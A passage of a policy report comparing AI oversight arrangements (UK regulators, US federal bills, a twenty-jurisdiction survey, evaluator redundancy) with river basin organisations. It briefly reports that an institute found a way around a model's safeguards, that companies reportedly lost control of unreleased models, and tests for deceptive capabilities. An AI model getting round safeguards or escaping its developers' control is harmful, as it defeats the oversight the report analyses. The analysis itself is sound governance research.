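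Fifteen authorities form 105 possible pairs, far too many for each pair to maintain a working relationship. A central office would need only 15 links, one to each authority. The Irish government planned such an office for August 2026 to coordinate the authorities. The Digital Omnibus has also moved some of the work to Brussels. Schwab and colleagues note that a defined class of developers now reports serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through member states.

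National authorities can also use older powers to stop a model, much as Commerce did. Reed and colleagues recount that in March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily prohibited ChatGPT because it was including personal data in its answers without a legal basis. The Italian authority was at least acting on a harm within its own field. But the effect was similar, because a regulator with a strong power over one aspect of a general-purpose product blocked the whole product for everyone in its territory.

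### What Ofcom could not investigate

Britain has no general AI statute. Schwab and colleagues count sixteen British instruments that deal with general-purpose AI. Only two are binding, and each covers a single sector. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit. It has no statutory mandate and can't compel a developer to change a model.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, does have legal powers, but they are limited. Early in 2026 it was investigating the social media platform X over illegal AI-generated images. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of its users encountering such images, but had no power to investigate how the chatbot Grok created them when used as a service separate from X.

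The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where one user may encounter content that another user has generated or shared. That includes a social network but not one person alone with a chatbot, so the images came within Ofcom's remit only when somebody posted them. If an image shows a real person, the data protection regulator may have a case of its own, so the gap may be in Ofcom's mandate more than in British law as a whole. These two regulators and two others already meet in a Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but the forum can't extend their legal powers.

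Banks depend on AI suppliers that financial supervisors don't regulate, but this gap may soon narrow. Reed and colleagues expect major AI providers to be designated "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them partly within financial regulation. A hospital or an employer that depends on the same supplier would gain little directly from the designation.

### One bank, three sets of rules

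Reed and colleagues also describe the clearest case of overlap. In their example, a bank lends in both Britain and the EU and uses AI to score borrowers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires the bank to monitor how the system treats customers, and the monitoring reveals bias. Before that, a regulator would have had to argue that the bank should have known about the bias, but now the bank's own records prove that it did.

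The same finding can be evidence that a firm has broken three sets of rules. Financial rules require firms to treat customers fairly, and data protection law requires them to process customers' data fairly. The AI Act requires anyone who uses a high-risk system to monitor it and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk.

The three sets of rules overlap but don't conflict, since all of them push the bank to remove the bias. The overlap can still do damage by discouraging the bank from looking for faults. Suppose that careful monitoring is worth 5 to the bank because it catches faults early, and that each regulator who learns of a fault costs the bank 2 in penalties and paperwork. The bank then gains 3 from monitoring if it has one regulator, but loses 1 if it has three. Reed and colleagues expect firms to prefer ignorance in such cases, though they argue from incentives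 and don't measure what banks do.

Regulators could also address this without merging. Schwab and colleagues found that a committee on AI in Indian finance recommended a tolerant, good-faith approach to firms that disclose incidents, and that India's planned incident database carries no threat of penalty. If the problem is the combined penalties a firm faces for disclosing an incident, regulators could reduce them by agreeing not to punish the same disclosure three times.

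The AI Act's duties for credit scoring do not apply until December 2027, so the bank now faces two sets of rules, not three. Once the duties apply, a financial firm will meet the Act's monitoring requirement by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. Legislators have already removed part of the overlap without creating a new agency.

Reed and colleagues go further and say that the frameworks which apply to an EU bank's credit scoring "ask incompatible questions of the same system". Besides data protection law and the AI Act, they list EU rules on investment services and consumer credit, equality law and national financial regulation. They don't identify any two requirements that a bank couldn't meet at once. The most likely conflict is over bias testing, because checking whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group may require data on ethnicity, which data protection law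 restricts. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose under safeguards, which partly resolves the conflict.

### Which risks federal documents leave out

Individual cases can't show how common gaps are. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for them across the whole US federal government. The study used 684 documents from an archive of AI policy, dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, including proposals as well as laws in force. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document dealt with 24 risks and 14 sectors. The researchers compared these scores with a separate survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5.

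For each risk and sector, they calculated a mismatch:

mismatch = (*v* − 1)/4 − *s*

Here *v* is the experts' rating and *s* is the share of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, so *v* is 5 and the first term is 1. Of the documents that mention this risk, 20% also mention finance, so *s* is 0.2 and the mismatch is 0.8. Hung and colleagues combined the 24 results for each sector into one score, and calculated a second score that also accounts for how much detail the documents give.

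Finance and health care had the largest mismatch once detail was taken into account. Finance appears in 93 of the 684 documents, and national security in 415. Labour gets even less coverage than finance. Only 36 documents mention the risk that AI will increase inequality or reduce job quality, and seven of those describe measures in any detail. Nine mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another. Some documents on cybersecurity call for several departments to coordinate without saying who is responsible for what.

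These are only possible gaps. The archive leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. Banks and hospitals, the two sectors with the worst scores, are among the most heavily regulated organisations in the country, so the method probably misses the most there. The size of a score also means little by itself. Experts rated most sectors as fairly vulnerable to most risks, and few documents cover every sector, so some mismatch is almost inevitable. Hung and colleagues accept these limits and ask readers to treat the scores as a ranking. They also count a narrow bill and a major executive order equally, and their cut-off date excludes everything from June. The finding on jobs seems more robust because it doesn't depend on the experts' ratings, but ordinary employment law may cover some of those harms too.

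### Twenty jurisdictions and nobody with the whole picture

Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries or territories, from Kenya to Japan, and the EU, all of which have to govern models built elsewhere. Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded the absence of a rule as a finding, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

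The researchers found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills containing 382 relevant provisions. Sectoral regulation accounted for about a quarter of each, with 25 documents and 97 provisions. The true share is probably higher, because they excluded general laws that never mention this kind of AI, and much of sectoral regulation consists of such laws. Of the nine sectors they found, financial services had the most provisions, with 21. Employment was not one of the nine.

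None of the 21 financial provisions is in a statute, yet Schwab and colleagues class 15 as enforceable. If a bank ignores its supervisor's guidance, the supervisor will raise it at the next inspection. Sectoral regulation can therefore have an effect without waiting for a legislature, which is a strength. But its reach is limited, since only four of the 97 sectoral provisions concern the evaluation of a model itself, and none of those four is enforceable.

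Of the 144 public bodies in the study, 113 existed before governments gave them any role in AI. Governments created the other 31 for AI, but only four of those have enforcement powers, and one of the four is only proposed in a Kenyan bill.

Incident reporting is the least developed area in the study. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and others use channels built for a different purpose. South Korea has a general AI law, but its only duty to report a serious AI incident is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so no AI-specific duty would require anyone to report the failure of a hospital's system. Channels built for other purposes also keep their original reporting criteria. An AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may never have to be reported to a regulator, however much harm it does.

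The study covers written rules, which may be enforced more or less strictly than their wording suggests. An expert told the researchers that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Schwab and colleagues also chose their jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions can't be generalised to the rest of the world. They based their four areas partly on EU law, which makes the EU look more complete than it might by another standard.

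None of those limits greatly weakens their finding about common causes. Every reporting duty they found requires one organisation to report on what it controls, and no document creates a body to put the reports together. The closest is a provision that directs a financial supervisor to understand all the models its own licensees use, but it covers one sector and relies on voluntary reports. If the same model made small errors in a bank, a hospital and a job centre, each error might fall below the reporting threshold, and no agency would be responsible for noticing that they were the same error.

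## What forms of integrated oversight are proposed for AI, and what is said for and against them?

One body has to receive reports from all the fields that share an error in order to notice it. Proposals for integrated AI oversight differ mainly in what else that body should be able to do. The table orders four forms by how much power they would take from existing agencies.

| Form | Who decides | Who pays | Who enforces | If agencies disagree |
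|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Each agency for itself | Each agency | Each agency, under its own law | Each goes its own way |
| Joint forum | The members, usually by consensus | The members | Each member, under its own law | Nothing happens unless someone above them steps in |
| Lead authority | The lead agency on linked questions, the others on the rest | Taxpayers or a levy on industry | The lead agency, for its own rules | The lead agency prevails within its remit |
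| Single regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers or a levy on industry | The regulator | Its head settles the matter internally |

Most American proposals from the second half of 2026 are versions of the lead authority, although their supporters call them commissions, standards bodies or licensing systems.

### Agencies that keep their powers

Information sharing takes few resources, but agencies can only share what reaches them. The Federation of American Scientists says in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Without something similar, the information agencies shared would mostly cover what developers had chosen to test.

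The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi made the best-known case for coordinating agencies without merging them. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), they argued that American lawmakers will keep giving several agencies power over the same problem, and that mergers won't solve the resulting difficulties. They argued that coordination can reduce conflict while preserving each agency's expertise and the benefits of agencies watching one another. The tools include legal duties to consult, signed agreements between agencies and joint rules. Under the Endangered Species Act, for instance, a federal agency whose project may harm a protected species has to consult wildlife officials first. In 2010 the environmental and road safety regulators issued joint rules that let carmakers meet greenhouse gas and fuel economy standards with a single fleet.

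A duty to consult might have required the UK AI Security Institute to ask the data protection regulator about the risk to outsiders before testing a model with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The Institute could still have gone ahead, but only after considering that risk.

Freeman and Rossi thought the president was uniquely placed to make agencies coordinate. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is an example, and it has already done more than hold meetings. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. No federal AI law requires this, so the deadline probably depends on the same unspoken threat as the voluntary review of new models.

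### From one broad draft to three narrower bills

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the proposal that came closest to treating the linked fields of security, labour and information together. Besides rules for frontier developers, it had disclosure requirements for mass layoffs related to AI and a study of content moderation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced within seven weeks, on 23 July, kept only the draft's frontier-oversight core, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

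The June draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Its proponents argued that a single federal baseline would reduce regulatory fragmentation (American Action Forum, *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that overriding so much state law made it worse than nothing as written. In the autumn, a Senate draft again combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

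By December the leading bills no longer included the override. A revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act all leave stronger state laws in place. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who tests the models and what requirements developers must meet.

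| Bill | Who tests | What a developer faces |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A possible block, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Approval before any advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, and a block if the commerce secretary finds a model too dangerous |

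An independent verification organisation is a private auditor that the government certifies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department, would license the auditors, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, defends this approach in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He argues that AI moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules, so the government should rely on a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. However, the developer chooses and presumably pays the verifier, so competition for customers will reward lenient verifiers unless they are held accountable for their mistakes.

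The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of one such framework, says there are only about five frontier laboratories. Government testers might therefore be quicker and more independent than a new private industry. But they need money. The institute says that any check by CAISI limits laboratories only as far as the agency can keep up with new releases. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the June draft budgets $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, or about $20 million a year for each laboratory if CAISI spent it all on testing.

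The three bills would remove few existing mandates. MONITOR would give a proper legal basis to the kind of approval that Commerce improvised in June using export law. Bank and hospital supervisors would keep their powers over how AI is used. Most of the duplication would be with state law. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent audits (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

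All three bills would give Commerce the final say on releases. A health regulator worried about a chatbot that reinforces delusions would have to persuade Commerce to act, or wait and use its own powers after the release. Commerce also has the job of promoting American business, which gives it reasons to let a profitable model through.

The SAFE AI Act would also deal with spillovers without needing agencies to agree, by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose that measures A and B in the earlier example are two ways for a developer to test a model. A developer that pays only its own costs prefers A, which does more damage to outsiders, but one that also has to pay for the damage prefers B. Liability works for a break-in with an identifiable victim, but it would do little about jobs that firms never advertise, because no one could prove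 who lost them.

The sponsors' outline, published with the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), adds civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Their main complaint is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then developers will have released several more generations of models.

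### A regulator that the industry pays for

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American stockbrokers fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

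The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says the model could work but identifies five unresolved problems, concerning independence, national security, legitimacy, access to models and talent, and measurement. Two of its three writers are former senior AI officials, one from the National Security Agency and the other from the federal standards institute. On independence, it compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the issuers that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It therefore proposes forbidding industry money for writing safety standards and letting companies pay only for shared testing equipment.

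Their point about legitimacy matters more for linked risks. They argue that the public would not trust a body that tests for what companies and security agencies fear while nobody examines jobs, privacy or inequality. A FINRA-style body would handle several security questions together but leave the labour and information agencies as separate as they are now.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA is a poor precedent for self-regulation. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, the SEC oversees and approves its work, and federal courts have tied its legitimacy to that supervision. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite Better Markets, an advocacy group, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight. A similar body for AI with no agency overseeing it would presumably do worse. Some in the industry dislike even this much regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's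 chief executive, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

### A commission or a new agency

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a more powerful body. Its five members could investigate companies, require reports, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts would review the rules and penalties, and probably the emergency orders. Sunstein leaves open whether the commission should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

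Sunstein's sketch would add a commission alongside the existing agencies, which would keep their mandates, and require it to consult other officials in certain cases. His examples of officials it might consult are the secretaries of defence and state and the president's budget director, none of whom regulates hiring or medicine. If the commission consulted only them, it would be well placed to weigh security against foreign policy but would need another way to learn about harm in a hospital. Sunstein calls the notes preliminary and incomplete, and the list could easily be extended.

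Ramzanali and Lenhart want an agency with a broader remit, which would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. They compare the present situation to "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later changes to code harder. They argue that governments build up "regulatory debt" when they apply laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. One of their examples is the use of export controls against Anthropic.

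This proposal comes closest to a single regulator. The Federal Trade Commission already handles much of the competition and privacy work, so Congress would have to transfer those powers or set the boundary between the two agencies' work. The advantage is that one body would oversee both a chatbot and the data and market power behind it. But a bank's supervisor would probably also still oversee the bank's use of the chatbot.

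### Reasons to combine, and reasons not to

The usual reason for giving one body more power is spillovers, the effects that decisions in one field have on others. A regulator responsible for harm in several fields has to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another, but only among the fields in its remit. The three bills concentrate on the dangers of frontier models, so they would help with a conflict between testing and cybersecurity, but not obviously with one between security and employment.

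The need to pool expertise is a better argument for the current proposals. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that people who can test frontier models are scarce and work mostly for private companies. If the financial, medical and labour regulators each recruited their own testers, they would bid against one another for the same few people. However, agencies can share a testing laboratory and still keep their power to act on its results, so the scarcity of testers is a clearer argument for a single laboratory than for a single regulator.

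A single body also gives companies one point of contact and can't pass problems on to another agency. In the talks before the June export order, Anthropic faced officials from several parts of government at once. With a single regulator, a developer would at least know whose decision counted, and the public would know whom to blame.

The first argument against combining regulators is that field knowledge would be lost. A bank supervisor knows which errors in a lending model would break the law and which are harmless, and its inspectors already visit the bank. Generalists who took over would have to learn this or keep consulting the people they replaced. A lead authority that regulates only the models avoids most of this problem, which may be one reason Congress is considering that form rather than a full merger.

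Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to assess. A developer that wants lenient treatment has to win over five sets of officials if five agencies regulate it, but only one set if there is a single regulator. Developers are already trying to influence the design of AI regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and said it would arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Lobbying over a bill isn't capture, though. Splitting powers among many weak agencies also does not reliably prevent capture, because a small agency depends more on the industry for information and so can fall under its influence more easily than a large one.

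### Accounting as a model

The most serious objection in the United States is now that the president could control an AI regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Gadinis argues that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Gadinis concludes that the president could dismiss the head of any new AI regulator at will, and applies this objection to the Senate majority leader's plan for an office that could block releases, the Treasury's version of FINRA, and Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place.

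Gadinis's alternative builds on what companies already do. They publish safety frameworks, document their models' weaknesses and admit some outside testers. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But companies can't provide independent confirmation that they follow their own procedures, so Gadinis wants an independent board to write a standard and a corps of auditors to check each laboratory against it.

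International accounting standards came about in a similar way:

1. In 1973 the accounting profession set up its own standards committee in London.
2. The SEC later refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed.
3. In 2001 reformers separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Members became full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control.
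4. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could join the board, but no say over the standards themselves.

More than 140 jurisdictions now require these standards.

A day before the essay appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups urged Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. This is a fair objection to starting from company practice, but a weaker one to the finished design, whose board would be independent of the companies.

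The history of accounting raises a bigger difficulty. The committee reformed because the SEC refused to recognise its rules, and companies follow the standards because governments require them to. The SEC now answers to the president too. A president who disliked an AI standard could tell officials to stop recognising it. Gadinis can reply that withdrawing recognition is public and leaves the text of the standard unchanged, while a president who controls a regulator can influence its decisions quietly.

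Sunstein accepts that Congress probably can't make an AI commission independent. A president could publicly promise not to remove its members without good cause, although nobody could enforce the promise.

AI auditors would also have fewer established methods to rely on than accountants do. The Council on Foreign Relations says there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and that a model's certification is no longer reliable if the system later changes. An auditor could confirm that a laboratory had followed its procedures and still not know whether the model was safe.

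### What a second checker is worth

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau questioned the assumption that duplication in government is wasteful. Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares. If each of two separate brake circuits in a car fails one time in ten, both fail at once only one time in a hundred. Landau argued that overlapping agencies can protect the public in the same way, provided that one agency's failure doesn't cause the other's.

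Suppose two agencies examine AI models and each misses 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, the second agency misses 20% of the faults that the first one missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. If they fail on exactly the same faults, they still miss 20% together, and the second agency adds nothing but cost. Most real pairs would fall somewhere between. If each agency misses a share *q* of faults and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones, the share that both miss is

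*q*² + *r* *q*(1 − *q*).

With *q* at 0.2 and *r* at 0.5, the pair misses 12%. A single merged agency with both budgets might do better or worse. It would beat this pair if the extra money reduced its misses to 10%, but it would still do worse than a pair whose mistakes were independent.

AI evaluators may make the same mistakes as one another because they draw on the same benchmarks, recruit from the same few companies and depend on the developer for access. If a developer hired one verification organisation to satisfy both Illinois and a federal regulator, both certificates would rest on the same check. Outside scrutiny does sometimes find faults, however. Gadinis mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch. Anthropic discovered its January break-in, which its own search had missed, while preparing material for an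 outside evaluator. Neither case shows how many faults the developer and the evaluator both missed.

Agencies can also make less effort when each expects the other to catch mistakes. If two agencies each miss 45% of faults as a result, together they miss about 20% even if their errors are independent, which is no better than one careful agency.

Extra checkers also cause more false alarms, and the effect depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose two independent agencies each wrongly object to 10% of safe models.

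| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One agency decides | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two can block | 4% | 19% |
| Both must agree to block | 36% | 1% |

Two agencies that have to agree before acting are more likely to let a dangerous model through than one agency acting alone. A joint forum that works by consensus can therefore weaken protection if its members give up the right to act separately.

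The same arithmetic applies to the states. After *Slaughter*, federal agencies may still make independent technical mistakes, but political pressure from the White House could affect all of them at once. State authorities don't answer to the president, so overriding state law could remove the regulators most likely to resist when federal ones yield to that pressure. But each additional authority with a veto also increases the share of safe models that get blocked. Five independent authorities that each wrongly block about 10% of safe models would together block 41% of them, and fifty would block far more.

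Whether a second veto is worth having depends on which mistake does more harm. In the table, it stops a further 16% of dangerous models and blocks a further 9% of safe ones. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the second veto is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 56 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon seems to meet that condition easily, but a customer service chatbot probably doesn't.

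## What happened when countries set up river basin organisations?

Governments that wanted integrated water management had to decide how much power to take from existing agencies, and proposals for integrated AI oversight raise the same question. These governments usually set up river basin organisations, which manage or coordinate water across a whole basin. Meijerink and Huitema (2017), in *The institutional design, politics, and effects of a bioregional approach*, compared such organisations in Canada, the United States, Britain, Germany, Portugal, South Africa, Ukraine, Afghanistan, Mongolia, Thailand and Australia. They worked with 27 colleagues, who mostly wrote about basins they already knew.

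Cases chosen in this way can't show how often basin organisations succeed, and they are weak evidence about the effect on rivers. The researchers graded each organisation good, average or poor, largely on expert judgement. They could not grade the environmental effect of five of the eleven, because the organisation was too new or because too many other bodies also affected the water. Statistical comparisons of many places deal better with the influence of other bodies. The case studies are much stronger evidence on who gained power, who refused to give it up and who paid.

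### Four types

Meijerink and Huitema sort the organisations by where their powers come from.

| Type | Source of its powers | Basins in the study | Grade for coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Legislation that makes it independent of other public bodies | Portugal's river basin districts | Average |
| Agency | A government that delegates specific tasks to it | Erft (Germany), Oregon (US), Breede-Overberg (South Africa) | Good in all three |
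| Coordinating | Governments or departments that agree to work through it | Mackenzie (Canada), Ping (Thailand) | Poor in both |
| Partnership | Its founding members, who join voluntarily | Westcountry Rivers Trust (England) | Good |
| Agency and coordinating body together | Both of the above | Murray-Darling (Australia), and basins in Ukraine, Afghanistan and Mongolia | Average in Australia, poor in the other three |

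Most real organisations mix these types. Oregon's board, for instance, is legally an agency but works much like a partnership. Water scholars have tended to favour the autonomous type, but the study includes only one example, in Portugal, which the national government later began turning back into an agency.

Meijerink and Huitema suggest that a lighter coordinating or partnership body may achieve more in the long run, because a powerful one provokes rivals who try to win their powers back. Their grades only partly support this. The partnership did well, but it works in a small area and complements the existing authorities instead of competing with them. Both basins that had only a coordinating body did badly. The grades can't show that agencies work better either, since the effect of the type of organisation is hard to separate from that of the country. In Ukraine, Afghanistan and Mongolia,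 foreign donors had pushed for the reform, and the older institutions carried on much as before.

### New bodies on top of old ones

Meijerink and Huitema found that basin organisations rarely took over tasks from several ministries, although reformers had often hoped they would. Governments normally added the new body on top of the old ones and took care to limit its powers, and most of the organisations had very little money.

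The Mackenzie River Basin Board in northern Canada had a secretariat of one person. The downstream Northwest Territories wanted the board to have more power, but upstream provinces refused. Governments also bypassed the board when they set up a joint monitoring programme for the tar sands region. The board answers to ministers, but nobody holds the ministers to account for its progress.

Oregon's board had 27 staff and a fixed 7.5% of the state's lottery revenue. In Ukraine, water users' fees went to the national government, which made only 30% of them available for managing water.

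In Afghanistan, officials accepted river basin organisations mainly because they wanted European Union money for dams and canals, according to research on the case. The designers largely ignored the Abandaz, a customary system for settling disputes between upstream and downstream users. When water ran short, the imported arrangement failed at once, and people fell back on a mixture of formal and customary rules that worked reasonably well.

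### The Erftverband: members pay and vote

The most successful agency in the study is the Erftverband, a water board in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Brown coal mining expanded rapidly there in the 1950s. Mines have to pump out groundwater to stay dry, and nearby towns needed the same water. The state gave the board a stronger legal basis to settle how to share the groundwater, although the coal industry's association thought this unnecessary. The board's work later grew to include pollution.

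The board took over an unusually large set of tasks. It manages groundwater and rivers, floods, sewerage, waste water treatment and water supply. Water users and polluters have to be members. They generally pay according to how much water they use or pollute, and those who pay more have more votes. The state delegated the board's mandate, so it can still change it.

Suppose the board needs 100 a year, and a paper mill pays 30 of this because of its waste water. The mill has a large say in how the board spends the money, but the other members can outvote it. If the mill cleans up its waste water, its bill and its voting power both fall. It therefore has a reason to pollute less even if nobody orders it to, and the board has money to treat the remaining pollution.

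The rule has a weakness too, because people who pay nothing directly, such as anglers, have no vote of their own. Mining companies also have exceptions to the usual basis for charging.

The researchers rated the Erftverband good on coordination, accountability, legitimacy and environmental effect. They judged that such boards solve problems better than the authorities in parts of the state without them. That comparison is useful, but it relies heavily on the views of decision-makers and stakeholders, some of whom run the boards, and it only covers the period up to about 2014.

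### The Ping: departments keep the money

Thailand set up river basin organisations after the financial crisis of 1997–98, when the Asian Development Bank, the World Bank and the Global Water Partnership promoted them. The National Water Resources Committee endorsed the idea. This led to a committee for the Ping river basin, in the north, and a working group for the smaller Mae Kuang watershed.

These bodies took over only planning and coordination, while government departments kept the budgets and the power to carry out projects. Members formally made decisions together, but Meijerink and Huitema describe the departments as essentially the only voters who mattered. A department could also let a plan it disliked pass and then withhold the money for it. Meanwhile, local governments were gaining larger budgets and more responsibility for natural resources within their own borders, which made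 it harder to plan by watershed.

Ganjanapan and Lebel, who studied the case, wrote that the first decade went largely on "filling and re-filling committees", which rarely met. The committees avoided the difficult question of who should get how much water, and the decisions that mattered to the river were made elsewhere. The researchers rated both coordination and environmental effect as poor.

The Ping and the Erft both had a body responsible for the whole watershed, so territory can't explain the difference between them. Control of money is a more likely explanation. But Thailand also lacked the urgent local conflict that made the German towns and mines need a board, and two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The evidence on both ends around 2014.

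### South Africa: nineteen agencies on paper

Until the 1990s, South African law tied most water rights to riverside land, and most of that land belonged to white owners. The National Water Act of 1998 was meant to change this. It provided for catchment management agencies, which would allocate water, protect rivers and give local users a say.

South Africa's government planned 19 catchment management agencies. It cut the number to nine in March 2012 and later to six, according to a ministerial statement published by People's Assembly, a site that tracks the country's parliament. Agencies were established on paper long before they began working. In 2014 Bizcommunity's *Three new water management agencies established* listed Pongola-Umzimkulu among the new agencies. *DWS launches four more catchment management agencies* (Odendaal, 2024) lists the same name among the four that the water department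 launched in June 2024. Until then, 26 years after the National Water Act, only two agencies had been working.

All six now exist, the water minister told a parliamentary committee, according to a May 2026 summary of the meeting by SA Policy Space, a New York University project. They are Limpopo-Olifants, Vaal-Orange, Pongola-Umzimkulu, Mzimvubu-Tsitsikamma, Breede-Olifants and Inkomati-Usuthu.

The agencies are taking over monitoring, enforcement and work on water licences. Municipalities are still responsible for sewage works, a major source of the pollution that the agencies are supposed to control. The minister appoints the agencies' boards, and the national department leads consultations on the charges that fund them, as SAnews' *DWS engages water users on proposed raw water tariffs* (2026) shows for the Vaal-Orange agency. The agencies are eventually supposed to fund themselves from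 those charges, but several still depend on the department's money and struggle to collect what users owe.

Members of the committee also complained about slow licensing and asked whether the agencies could respond to pollution incidents in time. Some agencies blamed a lack of staff. The department has attributed some of its missed targets to the transfer of work to the agencies, according to a statement by the Parliament of South Africa. For now, the handover seems to have left both the agencies and the department short of capacity.

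Breede-Overberg, the only South African agency in the comparison, did better. The researchers rated its coordination as good and its effect on the river as unknown. It had start-up funding from the ministry and collected charges from users. It later became part of Breede-Olifants.

The reform's results on equity look poor. *Decentralisation derailed* (Jalisa, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of integrated water management in South Africa, selected from 1,312 records for their quality and their focus on policy and law. Nine found that the old imbalances of power persisted, and four found evidence of equitable participation. Black South Africans controlled only about 5.8% of agricultural water use by 2024, and Black women less than 1%. Irrigation boards, which white commercial farmers had dominated, were supposed to become inclusive water user associations, but in the Thukela basin a participant told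 researchers that "the irrigation boards will continue to function as usual".

The evidence in Jalisa's review supports the claim that decentralisation did not remove inequality, but not Jalisa's stronger conclusion that it deepened it. The review has no comparison group, and for most of the period the national department still ran water in most of the country because the agencies did not exist. The minister's control over board membership also complicates the argument, because researchers on the Breede-Overberg case thought the state probably needed this power to stop established farmers from dominating poorer users.

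### The Murray-Darling: a federal plan and state powers

The Murray-Darling basin in Australia covers more than a million square kilometres across four states and the Australian Capital Territory. It produces 40% of the country's irrigated farm output, according to *Blueprint for the next Murray Darling Basin plan* (2026) by the Wentworth Group, a group of environmental scientists and policy experts. For years the governments ran the basin through a commission in which each state had a veto. Upstream states wanted water for irrigation, while South Australia, at the river's end, wanted it to keep flowing.

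After severe drought in 2006–07, Australia's federal government created the Murray–Darling Basin Authority under the Water Act 2007, and the power to plan for the whole basin moved to the federal level. The Authority drafts a Basin Plan, which limits how much water users may take, and the federal minister decides on it. The states accepted this reluctantly in return for federal money. They still license and police water users and build most of the works the plan depends on.

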